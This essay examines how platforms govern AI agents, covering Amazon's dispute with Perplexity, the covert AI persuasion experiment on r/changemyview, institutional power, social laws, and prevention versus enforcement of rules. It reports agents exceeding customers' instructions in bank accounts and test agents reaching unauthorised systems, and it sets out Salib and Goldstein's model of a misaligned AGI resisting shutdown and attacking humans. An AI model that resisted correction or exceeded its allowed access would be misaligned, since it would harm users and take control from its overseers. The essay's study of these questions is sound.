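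Goldman also worries that if every website can set its own contractual barriers, people will run a legal risk whenever they visit a site without first checking whether they are allowed to.

### The case for host control

The host has to deal with the consequences of an agent's mistakes. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports that there are no standards for who is liable when an agent buys something its user didn't want. One interviewee said that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund. The sums are larger at a bank. Axios reported in October that some agents inside customers' accounts had tried to do more than the customers asked, although Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports no confirmed losses.

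A bank also can't reliably tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, since both may log in with the right password. Amazon similarly complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

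Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions of use, and Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't want the Assistant in its store. Goldman worries about contractual barriers but accepts that operators need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks. He asks why the law shouldn't back a preference that Amazon stated so plainly.

The users' case seems weakest on identification, because a right to choose an assistant doesn't obviously include a right to hide it from the shop. But a host that can recognise an agent can also block it, and Amazon had already said that Perplexity's agent was unwelcome. Signed requests would not remove that reason to hide. Agents are more likely to identify themselves where hosts admit some identified agents, as Schwab plans to with its read-only connections.

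### The experiment on r/changemyview

The Amazon case hardly involves other participants, because a shopper's agent deals mainly with the shop. Other participants were central to an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

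Over several months ending in early 2025, the researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that looked like ordinary members. They checked each comment before posting it, so the models did not post on their own. Some accounts made up a personal history, posing for example as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, they first used a second model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

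The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers knew this, but they thought that disclosure would make the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics committee advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators told members in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

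Their draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. That figure never went through peer review, and it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented personal histories in some of the comments. A poster persuaded by a supposed trauma counsellor may have been deferring to experience that the account didn't have.

Here the user's and the host's consent is not enough, though it might be in a shop. The researchers were the principals and agreed to their own experiment. Even if the moderators had approved it, they could only have allowed the accounts onto the forum. They could not have consented for a member who described something painful and got a reply from a fictional fellow victim.

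### Testing Singh's account of consent

The computer scientist Munindar Singh analyses consent in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), a conceptual paper that proposes research problems and tests no system. He is interested in agents whose decisions, while they are running, affect people other than their users. Broadly, he treats consent as an act by which one person makes it permissible for another to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Whether consent has this effect depends on what she outwardly did, whether she understood and freely intended it, and whether the law or an imbalance of power undermines it.

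The Comet user clearly meets the outward part of consent, because she typed the request. Whether she understood what she was agreeing to is less clear. According to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, users allege in a class action filed in November 2026 that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even if they have switched off the relevant setting and never opened the Assistant. If the allegation is true, her request for printer paper is hardly consent to that sharing. Consent to one task also doesn't extend to the next. The banks worry that a customer will ask an agent to review her finances and find that it has moved her money.

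Amazon's warning to Muse's users refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A court may well enforce that contract, but it is weak evidence that shoppers freely gave up the choice of their own software, because many of them have probably never read the conditions and could not have negotiated them.

Singh's conditions can show whether someone's consent is valid, but they are less help with the question that divides Amazon and Perplexity, which is whether Amazon's consent was necessary. A refusal only matters if the party refusing had a right to control the thing in question. Amazon plainly controls its servers. The contract claims may eventually resolve whether it also controls which software a customer uses to read and click on its pages.

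Under this account, the answer is clearer for r/changemyview. Members had agreed to let strangers argue with them, and they showed this by posting their opinions there. But they reasonably believed that the strangers were people, because the rules said so and nobody told them about the experiment. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so a model instructed to respect consent could not have detected the problem from that prompt.

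Asking each of several million members in advance would have been impractical. The researchers could have asked the moderators to announce a trial period and label the threads involved, so that members who objected could stay out. But such a study would have measured how well AI persuades people who are on their guard.

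## How roles and rules give participants new powers

Consent, like many other acts, has an effect only because rules give it one. A member of r/changemyview could have changed what the Zurich researchers were entitled to do by agreeing, but a moderator could not have agreed on her behalf. Rules restrict participants, but they also let them do things that would otherwise be impossible, such as casting a vote, selling a house or bidding for a box of cod.

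### How one act counts as another

The philosopher John Searle gave constitutive rules a standard form: X counts as Y in context C. In the fish market, raising a hand (X) counts as making a bid (Y) while the auctioneer is calling prices (C). In the street, it might count as hailing a taxi, or as nothing. Constitutive rules can build on one another. The auctioneer's declaration turns the bid into a purchase, and the purchase puts the buyer in debt.

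Institutional power is the ability to change rights or duties by an act that the rules recognise. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give the example of banging a table with a wooden mallet, which closes a meeting only if the person holding the mallet has the power to close it. They follow Jones and Sergot (1996), who treated institutional power as a special case of one thing counting as another, in which the rules specify whose act counts, often by role. Banging the mallet causes a noise whatever the rules are, but it closes the meeting only because the rules count it as doing so. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard accordingly treat causing and counting-as as separate relations in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*.

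In everyday speech, "Alice made a bid" can mean either that she raised her hand or that she changed the current bid. Artikis and colleagues call her bid valid if she had the power to make it at that moment, and invalid otherwise. The auctioneer needs to know which bids are valid because only those can win.

### Being able, empowered, permitted and obliged

A committee vote that the chair closes with a mallet shows four things that are easy to confuse:

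- Ability: anyone who can reach the mallet can bang it on the table.
- Institutional power: when the chair bangs it, the vote closes. When the secretary bangs it, the vote stays open.
- Permission: the chair may close the vote only once every member present has voted.
- Obligation: the chair must close the vote by noon.

Suppose the chair bangs the mallet at half past eleven, while two members are still thinking. She didn't have permission to do so, but she had the power to close the vote, so it is closed. The two members can complain, and the committee may punish her, but the result stands until someone with the power to reopen the vote does so. If no rule forbids the secretary to bang the mallet, he has permission to do so, but he doesn't have the power to close a vote by doing it.

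The last two rules on the list can also conflict. If someone still hasn't voted at noon, the chair is both required to close the vote and forbidden to close it. Artikis and colleagues warn designers against obliging and forbidding a participant to do the same thing at the same time.

The relationship between power and permission varies between systems. In some, participants are always permitted to use the powers they have. In others, they are permitted to perform an action if and only if they have the power to perform it. A designer may also want to forbid an action while leaving the power in place. For example, a committee might forbid its chair to close a vote early but leave the chair able to do so in an emergency and justify it afterwards.

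TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia without bot approval. It lacked permission, but it had the power to edit because the software accepted its edits like anyone else's. After the block, it could still write a complaint on its talk page, but it no longer had the power to file one.

A host has more work to do after a forbidden but valid act than after an invalid one, because only the valid act changes the system, and the change lasts until someone reverses it.

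### A bid for a box of cod

In an electronic institution, software decides whether each message is valid. d'Inverno and colleagues specify how it does this, using a bid in the fish market as their example. At each point in the auction, the designer has listed the possible "lines", a term they borrow from the theatre. A line consists of a pattern that a message must fit, constraints that must hold, and updates that follow if they do. The line for a bid, slightly abridged, is:

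- Pattern: commit, bid(!good, !current price), from ?agentX as bidder to !agentY as auctioneer
- Constraint: ?agentX.credit ≥ !current price
- Update: ?agentX.credit := ?agentX.credit − !current price

An exclamation mark means the software fills in the value from what has already happened, while a question mark means the new message supplies it.

The auctioneer, John Smith, has just offered cod at 10 euros. A bidder called John Doe sends a message committing himself to buy it at that price. The example doesn't say how much credit he has, so suppose it is 25 euros. The software then takes six steps:

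1. It collects all the lines available at this point in the auction.
2. It takes the message pattern from each line.
3. It fills in the history. The good becomes cod, the current price becomes 10 euros and the auctioneer becomes John Smith. The pattern now reads: any bidder may commit to John Smith to buy cod at 10 euros.
4. It compares John Doe's message with the patterns. Exactly one has to match, or the software reports an error. The bid pattern matches if ?agentX is John Doe.
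5. It records in the history that ?agentX is John Doe.
6. It checks the constraint. John Doe's 25 euros cover the price, so the bid is valid. The auction moves to its next stage and his credit falls to 15 euros.

If John Doe has only 8 euros of credit, the first five steps go as before, but the constraint fails at step 6. The auction's state doesn't change, and the software removes the new entry from the history. John Doe gets an error message and keeps his 8 euros.

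The software has to record the bidder before it checks the credit, because the record identifies whose credit to check. A bid of 9 euros fits no pattern, so it fails earlier, at step 4, as does a bid from someone acting as a seller. John Doe's power to bid depends on his role, his credit and the stage of the auction, so he can lose it without doing anything if the auctioneer moves the auction on.

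Writing the rule in symbols also forces the designer to decide borderline cases. d'Inverno and colleagues say in words that a bidder's credit must be higher than the price, but their formula also accepts credit equal to the price. If the cod is priced at 10 euros, a bidder with exactly 10 euros would get it under the formula but not under the worded rule.

Their fuller auction has two lines with the same pattern, one for bidders with enough credit and one for bidders without. If step 4 is taken literally, both lines match and there is no way to choose between them, so a programmer would have to check the credit sooner. Bidding is also free in that version, because the charge comes only when the auctioneer declares the winner.

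The six steps make it hard for a participant to break a rule and still have the action count, as the chair does by closing a vote early. If the designer writes a restriction into the constraints, an action that breaks it has no effect. This works well for credit, which the software can look up, but it would work less well for a rule against bidding in bad faith, because the software has no access to a bidder's reasons.

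### Roles in a team of people and agents

Roles usually attach conditions to the powers they give. A buyer in the fish market can bid but must also have a credit balance that the market can read and reduce. Roles can also limit or include one another. In another example from d'Inverno and colleagues, a committee's chair may take on any member's responsibilities, but an ordinary member can't do what the chair does.

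*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes using roles and norms to run teams in which a few people work with tens or hundreds of AI agents. The people mostly lead and design, and the agents specialise in work such as coding or testing. A coding agent must scan its work for security and privacy flaws before adding it to the shared code, and may not add code that leaks private data. The agent that leads the team may create branches, separate copies of the code to work on.

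Each norm specifies two parties, a condition and what should happen when the condition is met. In one norm between the coding agent and the testing agent, the testing agent is responsible for testing for privacy leaks once someone has implemented a task. The coding agent can then expect the test to be done.

Team members can also create new obligations by making commitments. Dam and colleagues write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that x commits to y that if r happens, u will follow. For example, the testing agent commits to the coding agent that test results will be available if the coding agent submits a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code).

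People make commitments in ordinary language. For example, a team lead tells the coding agent that she will review its pull request within a day, and a language model turns this into C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h). Her sentence counts as a commitment, just as a raised hand counts as a bid, so a person now owes a program a review. If someone breaks a commitment, the system can create another, such as one that passes the job to a different reviewer.

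The translation is a likely weak point because people often say "I'll look at it tomorrow" without meaning to promise anything. The context C in Searle's formula is also much vaguer in a team chat than in an auction, where a buyer knows that raising his hand may cost him money. A team lead might not know that a passing remark has started a 24-hour countdown, so it would be sensible to ask her to confirm the commitment before it takes effect.

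Dam and colleagues also want each agent to check its own goals, then its plans, then its actions against the norms. For example, an agent building a login system would reject a plan that put secret access keys directly in the code. If it later found that a misconfigured tool was recording users' internet addresses, it would delete the addresses. This could catch honest mistakes early, but the rest of the team can't see whether an agent is checking itself, whereas the fish market's software doesn't depend on John Doe to check his own credit.

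Permission is different from power here too. The lead agent's permission to create branches doesn't stop the testing agent from creating one if the code repository accepts branches from every account. To prevent that, the team would also have to set the repository's access controls.

Most of the proposal is still a plan. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent, but they have not yet implemented the norms and commitments between agents or studied how people interact with the agents.

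### Powers an AI agent could hold in its own right

A host can attach any power it likes to a role and let software fill that role, but the power exists only within the host's system. The platform iLands lets its agents earn money and hold assets, but if iLands emptied an agent's account, the agent could not sue. Outside such systems, current law treats AI systems as property, and the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity called the shopping agent a tool. When a wholesaler's agent buys cod, the wholesaler owns the fish and has to pay for it.

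Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that law should eventually give some AI systems the power to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. Their proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans without supervision. They don't require it to be conscious, since corporations already have these rights without being conscious. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they add nation-states to the comparison.

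Their reason is human safety. An AGI may well have different goals from its owner, because nobody knows how to reliably give AI the goals people want. The company that owns it would then want to switch it off or retrain it, because a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 per cent. The AGI would want to prevent this, since it couldn't pursue its current goals afterwards. Each side therefore has a reason to disable the other first.

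Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The following payoffs are invented to show the structure, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking either way, and so does the AI, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

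Salib and Goldstein consider two simpler legal remedies and reject both. The first is to impose duties on the AGI and punish it for breaking them, but an AGI that already expects to be switched off has little more to lose. The second is to give it a right not to be switched off arbitrarily, but they doubt people could credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable. *Beyond Control*, a forum summary of their argument, adds that a small shift in the balance of power could end this kind of peace. The right also creates nothing new to share, since it protects the AGI only at its owner's expense.

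People might trade an AGI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer, and each side would get something it values more than what it gives up. Contract rights let both rely on the exchange, and property rights let the AGI keep what it earns. Billions of small exchanges like this would make peace worth more than victory. Salib and Goldstein cite the idea that countries that trade heavily with each other may be less likely to go to war. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

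Suppose that years of trade raise the payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 10 for each side. If the AI holds back, humans now get 10 by holding back too and only 4 by attacking. But if humans expect the AI to attack, attacking is still their better choice, because it gets them 1 instead of 0. With these numbers, trade rights make peace stable once both sides expect it, but they don't create that expectation.

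Salib and Goldstein respond to the objection that people may soon have nothing to sell. They argue that people may stay better than AI at some valuable tasks, and that they can still trade even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI does research worth 1,000 euros an hour and can check laboratory equipment twice as fast as a person. If it spends an hour on the checks, it gives up 1,000 euros of research, so it does better to pay a person less than that to do them in two hours. This argument, from comparative advantage, depends on AI labour being scarce. If the AI can run another copy of itself for a few euros an hour, the copy can do the checks. Salib and Goldstein claim only that worthwhile trade may last much longer than many people expect. Even if it does, the person's wage may not be enough to live on.

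The rights could also make an AGI more dangerous, because one that can trade could save its earnings and spend them on preparing an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. They also explore placing legal duties directly on AGIs, but think the rights have to come first. That order fits their argument about punishment, because an AGI with property and contracts has something to lose.

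A more cautious alternative is to leave all rights and duties with people, as the law does now. This seems adequate for an agent that buys printer paper or bids for fish, because its principal gave the order and can pay the bill. Salib and Goldstein think this arrangement will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long principals will remain in control, and someone who expects that to last indefinitely has little reason to accept the proposal.

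If AI systems got these rights, courts would also need to know which system held them. Suppose an AGI promises a hospital a cure in return for computing power, then runs as twenty copies. The hospital needs to know whether all twenty owe it the cure, and which of them owns the computing power. Salib and Goldstein, with Yonathan Arbel, proposed a "thick" identity that would give the hospital one lasting agent to sue.

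## Making forbidden actions impossible

A hospital can sue over a promise only after someone breaks it, but some hosts can arrange their systems so that a forbidden action never takes effect. This is prevention, which the technical literature calls regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves the action possible but detects it and punishes whoever took it.

The fish market uses prevention when its software rejects a bid that the buyer can't afford. It would need enforcement against buyers who secretly agreed to keep prices low, because each of their bids would look like an ordinary bid.

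### When a host can choose prevention

A host can prevent a forbidden action only if the action passes through technology the host controls and that technology can determine, at that moment, whether the action breaks the rule.

Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, in *Governing Agents on the Web*, illustrate the first requirement with a simplified system for allocating donated organs. Each hospital has a software agent that asks other hospitals' agents for an organ and receives offers. One rule forbids a hospital to accept an organ if it has already had the offer of a better match. How far the transplant authority can control this depends on where its software sits:

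- If the authority only publishes the rules on a server, it can change them at any time, but it can't see or block anything.
- If hospitals need a fresh certificate from the authority for each decision, it can refuse one to a hospital that has broken the rule. It still doesn't see how the hospitals negotiated.
- If all messages pass through the authority's own server, it sees every offer and can turn a forbidden acceptance into a rejection before it arrives.

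Even the last arrangement can't stop a hospital from exaggerating how urgently its patient needs a kidney. The false message passes through the server, but the software can't detect that it is false.

The second requirement is partly about time. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. On a summer afternoon, an agent for the electricity grid offers to pay an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours. The building operator's agent proposes to let the chilled water that cools the building run three degrees warmer. Every command first goes to a verifier, a program with a simplified thermal model of the building. The model predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 degrees, give or take one degree. The worst case is therefore 28.5 degrees, above the absolute ceiling of 28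 set by the rules, so the verifier blocks the command. The operator's agent then proposes a smaller rise with some extra cooling beforehand, which lowers the worst case to 27.9 degrees. The verifier accepts this 47 seconds after the grid's request, within the 60 seconds the contract allowed.

The building also has a carbon limit, but the verifier doesn't block commands that might exceed it. The host compares the limit with meter readings afterwards, and an agent that repeatedly exceeds it loses reputation and may eventually be excluded. Ghoroghi would block an action when the harm is immediate, the people harmed can't renegotiate and the verifier can check in time. An overheated office meets all three conditions. One afternoon's excess carbon does little harm, and the carbon forecast is less certain than the thermal model's predictions.

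### Social laws

A host that can block actions still has to decide which ones to block. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) treats this problem formally. One of its examples is a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. If the robots had to negotiate whenever two of them were about to collide, they might spend most of their time negotiating. A convention such as keeping to the right avoids head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller.

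A social law is a convention made up of constraints, each of which forbids agents to take a particular action under a particular condition. For example, a constraint might forbid a robot to move left when it is in an odd-numbered row.

The designer also lists the situations that agents may want to get into, called focal states. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is guaranteed to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The plan can specify a different action for each state, so the agent can react to what happens on the way.

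Each prohibition takes an option away from an agent, but it takes the same option away from everyone else, which makes the results of the agent's actions more predictable. Traffic rules, for example, let a driver count on completing a left turn at a junction, which might end in a crash if other drivers could do anything.

Suppose several robots share a grid of four rows and four columns. At each step, every robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots in one cell have collided. The robots can't see each other. One of Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws makes them all follow a single loop, which on this grid runs from cell 1 to cell 16 and back to 1:

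| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Row 1 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 1 |

The robots all move one cell along the loop at each step, so the gaps between them never change and they never collide. Every robot can reach every cell, which makes the law useful. But the law leaves the robots no choices, and a robot in cell 10 needs 15 moves to reach cell 9, right next to it. On a grid with n rows and n columns, a trip can take n² − 1 moves.

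If the robots can see the cells around them, a better law is possible. Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a network of one-way main roads over the grid, with first come, first served at junctions and a more complicated procedure for entering the blocks between the roads. Robots plan their own routes. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3n. This law has eight clauses, compared with one for the loop, but it gives the robots far more freedom.

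Both guarantees assume that every robot obeys. If a robot on the loop stops in cell 9, the robot behind it will crash into it. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens when some agents disobey, and Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that obeying may be irrational for some agents when agents have different designers. This problem doesn't arise where disobedience can be prevented, as it can for credit in the fish market, but a department full of robot programmers has to rely on everyone following the traffic law.

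### Why useful laws are hard to find

A person can work out a law for a small grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer, given the states, actions and focal states of any system, could find a useful law or report that none exists. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Broadly, this means that a computer can check a proposed solution fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

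The difficulty comes from how prohibitions interact. With 30 possible prohibitions there are about a billion combinations, and each further prohibition doubles the number. Testing them one at a time isn't enough, because one may help only when combined with another.

The proof turns a famously hard puzzle into a problem about laws. In the puzzle, the player sets switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition names three settings, such as "A on, B off or C on", and at least one must hold. In the law problem, an agent must pass through a series of states, one for each condition, and each state offers three actions that might take it forward, one for each setting. The action for "A on" works only if the law forbids the action for "A off", and the same goes for every other switch. The agent can therefore reach the end only if the law's prohibitions correspond to a solution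 to the puzzle. A fast method for finding useful laws would also solve every such puzzle fast.

This is less discouraging for designers than it sounds, because they only have to find the law once, before the system starts, so the search can be slow. The result also concerns the worst case. Finding a law is much easier for some kinds of system, such as a system where a robot's state divides into parts, like its position and its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. Designers can also sometimes skip the search, since they can see that a law like keeping to the right is useful without simulating every driver's route.

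### How much freedom a law leaves

A system can have many useful laws, and the loop shows that some are needlessly strict. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes choosing a minimal law. A useful law is minimal if lifting any of its prohibitions, without adding new ones, would break the guarantee.

Their example is a circular track, which we can picture as a clock face with twelve stations. Each robot can move one station clockwise, move one station back or stay put, and it can see two stations in each direction. A law that makes every robot move clockwise all the time is useful, but a robot at 3 o'clock that wants to get to 2 o'clock has to make eleven moves. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace it with two restrictions:

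- A robot may not stay put if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may move back only if both of the two stations behind it are free.

Suppose the only robots are at 3 and 4 o'clock. The one at 4 has a robot directly behind it, so it must move on to 5. The one at 3 may follow it to 4, stay at 3 or go back to 2, and none of these moves causes a collision. The law is minimal because also letting the robot at 4 stay would require forbidding the robot at 3 to move forward.

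Minimality can't rank every pair of laws, because it compares two laws only when one forbids everything the other forbids, and more. A ban on left turns and a ban on right turns might both be minimal, so the designer would need another reason to choose between them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest simplicity, which is roughly how little an agent needs to perceive to obey. On a two-lane road, "overtake only if nothing is coming" leaves drivers more freedom than "never overtake", but they can obey it only if they can see oncoming cars. The stricter rule may be better at night with poor headlamps.

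A designer could try to reach a minimal law by starting with a strict one and lifting its prohibitions one by one. But even deciding whether one prohibition can be lifted is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the switch puzzle. Lifting it lets one agent do something new, so the designer has to work out whether every other agent still has a plan that works if it does.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz do give a fast algorithm for an easier case, in which two agents each have a fixed route to follow:

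1. Start with no prohibitions, and assume that the first agent sticks to its route.
2. For each moment, list every state that the second agent could be in by then.
3. Go through the actions available to the second agent in each of those states. Forbid an action if it would knock the first agent off its route. Otherwise allow it, and add the state it leads to to the list for the next moment.
4. At the end of the route, swap the agents and repeat.

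The algorithm has been proven to produce a minimal law in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. The law stops an agent from wrecking another agent's route but never forces it to follow its own. This is close to the liberal principle that people may do as they like until they harm someone else. However, the algorithm protects only the routes the designer gave it, so an agent that later wants to go somewhere else has no guarantee of getting there.

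### Replacing the model inside the agents

If a host really makes forbidden actions impossible, they should stay impossible whatever is going on inside the participants. *Where Reliability Lives* reports a test of this in a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow, where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. A ledger checks each attempted action against the state of the simulated world. It either adds the action to a permanent history or refuses it and returns a reason that software can read. The experimenters chose five properties in advance:

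- There is only one accepted history.
- Every invalid attempt gets a refusal with a reason.
- Agents can recover their duties from the ledger alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The researchers then interfered with the agents, which were originally rule-based programs. First, they removed the filter that determined which observations an agent remembered. The number of stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted actions fell from about 17 per run to 6. In other runs, they shut the agents down partway through a task and restarted them. The restarted agents recovered their duties from the ledger and had an action accepted within twenty simulated minutes, without repeating any finished work.

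Next, they replaced the rule-based programs with a language model that had no memory of its own between restarts. In quiet runs, the model had between 321 and 429 actions accepted, compared with 16 to 18 for the original agents. When another party had reserved something the agents needed, the language model tried to use it between one and three times per run, compared with about 40 times for the original agents.

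Finally, they told the original agents about a batch of goods that didn't exist. Agents set to trust the source made about 900 attempts per run to act on this claim, as did agents that accepted it without any trust check. Agents set to distrust the source made none. The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts.

All five properties held in every run. That may be unsurprising, since the experimenters built the ledger to have them, but they argue that it is still worth checking, just as engineers check that a database designed to stay consistent does so under load. That seems fair, but the runs tested the ledger unevenly. The language model made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, and all of them were true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one.

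The agents were confused, misinformed or restarted, but none had a reason to look for a way around the ledger. The experiment used one simulated world and one replacement model, with three runs per condition, and the experimenters haven't released the software others would need to repeat it. The results are decent evidence that prevention can withstand incompetent agents, but they don't show how well it works against agents that are trying to cheat.

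It also shows that agents can still waste effort when forbidden actions are impossible. The false story never got into the settlement's history, but the agents that believed it wasted hundreds of attempts. If those agents had run on a paid language model, their principals would have had to pay for the attempts.

### Where prevention fails

Prevention does not stop actions that bypass the host's technology. AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached systems they were not authorised to enter. People can bypass a system too. If the transplant authority's server blocks a forbidden acceptance, two surgeons might still arrange the transfer by phone. The authority would then need enforcement, which requires a way to find out about the transfer and a penalty to threaten the surgeons with.

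Some failures come from cases that the designer didn't foresee. The loop law requires robots to move constantly, which doesn't work when one has to stop to assemble something. Shoham and Tennenholtz set aside workstation areas for this in their more flexible scheme, but someone has to plan for them in advance. A human traffic officer could wave the robot aside on the spot. Charpenay and colleagues call prescriptive regulation "quite brittle" for this reason, and want rules that leave agents room to find solutions suited to the circumstances.

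Other rules need judgement, and the host can be wrong about who did what. In a separate part of the Copperhollow study, saboteurs cut the supports in a mine at night, and an automated tribunal decided who or what had caused the later collapses. In an early version, it blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. The experimenters then added each safety reading's previous value to the records, so that a sudden alarm would prompt a closer look. False accusations fell to 4.

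The tribunal did much worse when it couldn't read the tool marks. It wrongly blamed someone in 60 of 102 cases when it could consult the inhabitants' beliefs, and when it couldn't, it accused nobody and left all 102 unexplained. The beliefs became helpful once the experimenters added a genuine eyewitness, so the problem was the evidence available to the tribunal. A host that automatically blocked anyone such a tribunal named would sometimes block innocent participants.

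A rule can also be so strict that legitimate goals become unreachable. Forbidding all robots to move would prevent collisions, but no robot could get anywhere. Uncertain predictions can have a similar effect even when the rule stays the same. In the office building, the verifier accepted the second plan because the predicted temperature was 26.9 degrees, give or take one. With a margin of two degrees, the worst case would have been 28.9, and the verifier would have blocked that plan too. Ghoroghi notes that real margins for this kind of model are often larger than one degree, so a real verifier might block many harmless plans. He therefore wants the verifier to give reasons for each refusal, with a right of appeal to human adjudicators and compensation when the verifier was at fault.

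### Does prevention take away autonomy?

Someone who faces a fine can still decide to break the rule and pay, but prevention removes that choice. The choice matters when the rule is wrong for the case at hand, as when a committee chair needs to close a vote early in an emergency. Prevention also takes away the chance to show good character, since a buyer who can't overbid doesn't show honesty by staying within his credit. On this view, prevention, unlike sanctions, fails to treat participants as people who can weigh reasons.

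Prevention removes one action and leaves every other choice open. A buyer at a fish auction still decides which fish he wants, how long to wait while the price falls and whether to bid at all. Removing an action may also protect other participants' choices, since a robot can only count on reaching its destination if the others can't block its way. Sanctions can also be harsher than prevention. A fine big enough to deter nearly everyone leaves little choice, and it can ruin someone who makes an honest mistake, whereas a rejected bid costs the bidder nothing.

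If the participant is an AI agent, making an action impossible mostly restricts its principal's autonomy. The principal may welcome this. A fish wholesaler, for example, may be glad that his agent can't overbid, because he would have to pay.

The reply seems right for credit checks, but it is weaker when the blocked action has no good substitute. For example, posting by hand is not a good alternative for a disabled user who relies on an agent to post on X. Minimality doesn't capture this, because it compares only which actions two laws forbid, not how much people need those actions.

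## Detecting and punishing violations

The auction house can't block a secret agreement between buyers not to bid against each other, so it has to rely on enforcement, which takes five steps:

1. Observe: the house notices that three wholesalers' agents never bid on the same lot.
2. Attribute: it works out who the agents' principals are.
3. Judge: it decides whether they had an agreement, since the wholesalers may simply want different fish.
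4. Sanction: it fines the wholesalers, for example, or limits what their agents can do.
5. Hear an appeal: a wholesaler can argue that the house got the facts or the rule wrong.

Errors in detecting or judging a violation carry over to the punishment. The automated tribunal in the Copperhollow simulation sometimes blamed innocent parties, so anyone it blamed would have needed a way to appeal. A host that lets a program judge and punish within seconds should start with sanctions it can undo, such as a warning or a frozen account, because any appeal will come after the punishment.

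### The deterrence condition

A participant that cares only about its own payoff will obey a rule if breaking it costs at least as much, on average, as it brings in:

p × S ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the host detects and punishes the violation, S is what the participant then loses, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a buyer gains 10 euros by breaking a rule and the house catches one violation in five. With a fine of 30 euros, the buyer pays 6 euros on average and still gains 4. The house can remove that gain by raising the fine to 50 euros, or by keeping it at 30 euros and catching one violation in three.

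Raising the fine is usually cheaper than catching more violations, but a participant can't lose more than it has. If the buyer has only 25 euros, the house needs to catch at least 40 per cent of violations, whatever fine it announces.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because participants who obey the rules may be punished anyway. If the host sanctions obedient participants with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × S ≥ G. If one honest buyer in twenty is wrongly fined, the fine in the example must rise from 50 euros to about 67. If honest buyers are as likely to be fined as cheats, no fine is large enough to deter cheating.

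The gain and the chance of detection also have to cover the same period. If a buyer gains 10 euros a day for five days and then faces a single one-in-five chance of detection, the total gain is 50 euros, so the fine would have to be 250 euros.

### Obeying for other reasons

Participants sometimes obey rules even when the fine is too small to deter violations. *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, 1999) treats obedience as a series of decisions by the agent.

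The agent first decides whether a demand is a norm. It checks whether the issuer has the authority to make demands, whether that authority covers the matter, and whether the demand applies to the agent. A wholesaler's agent might recognise the auction house's rule that winners must pay at once, but not an order to reveal how much the wholesaler is willing to spend.

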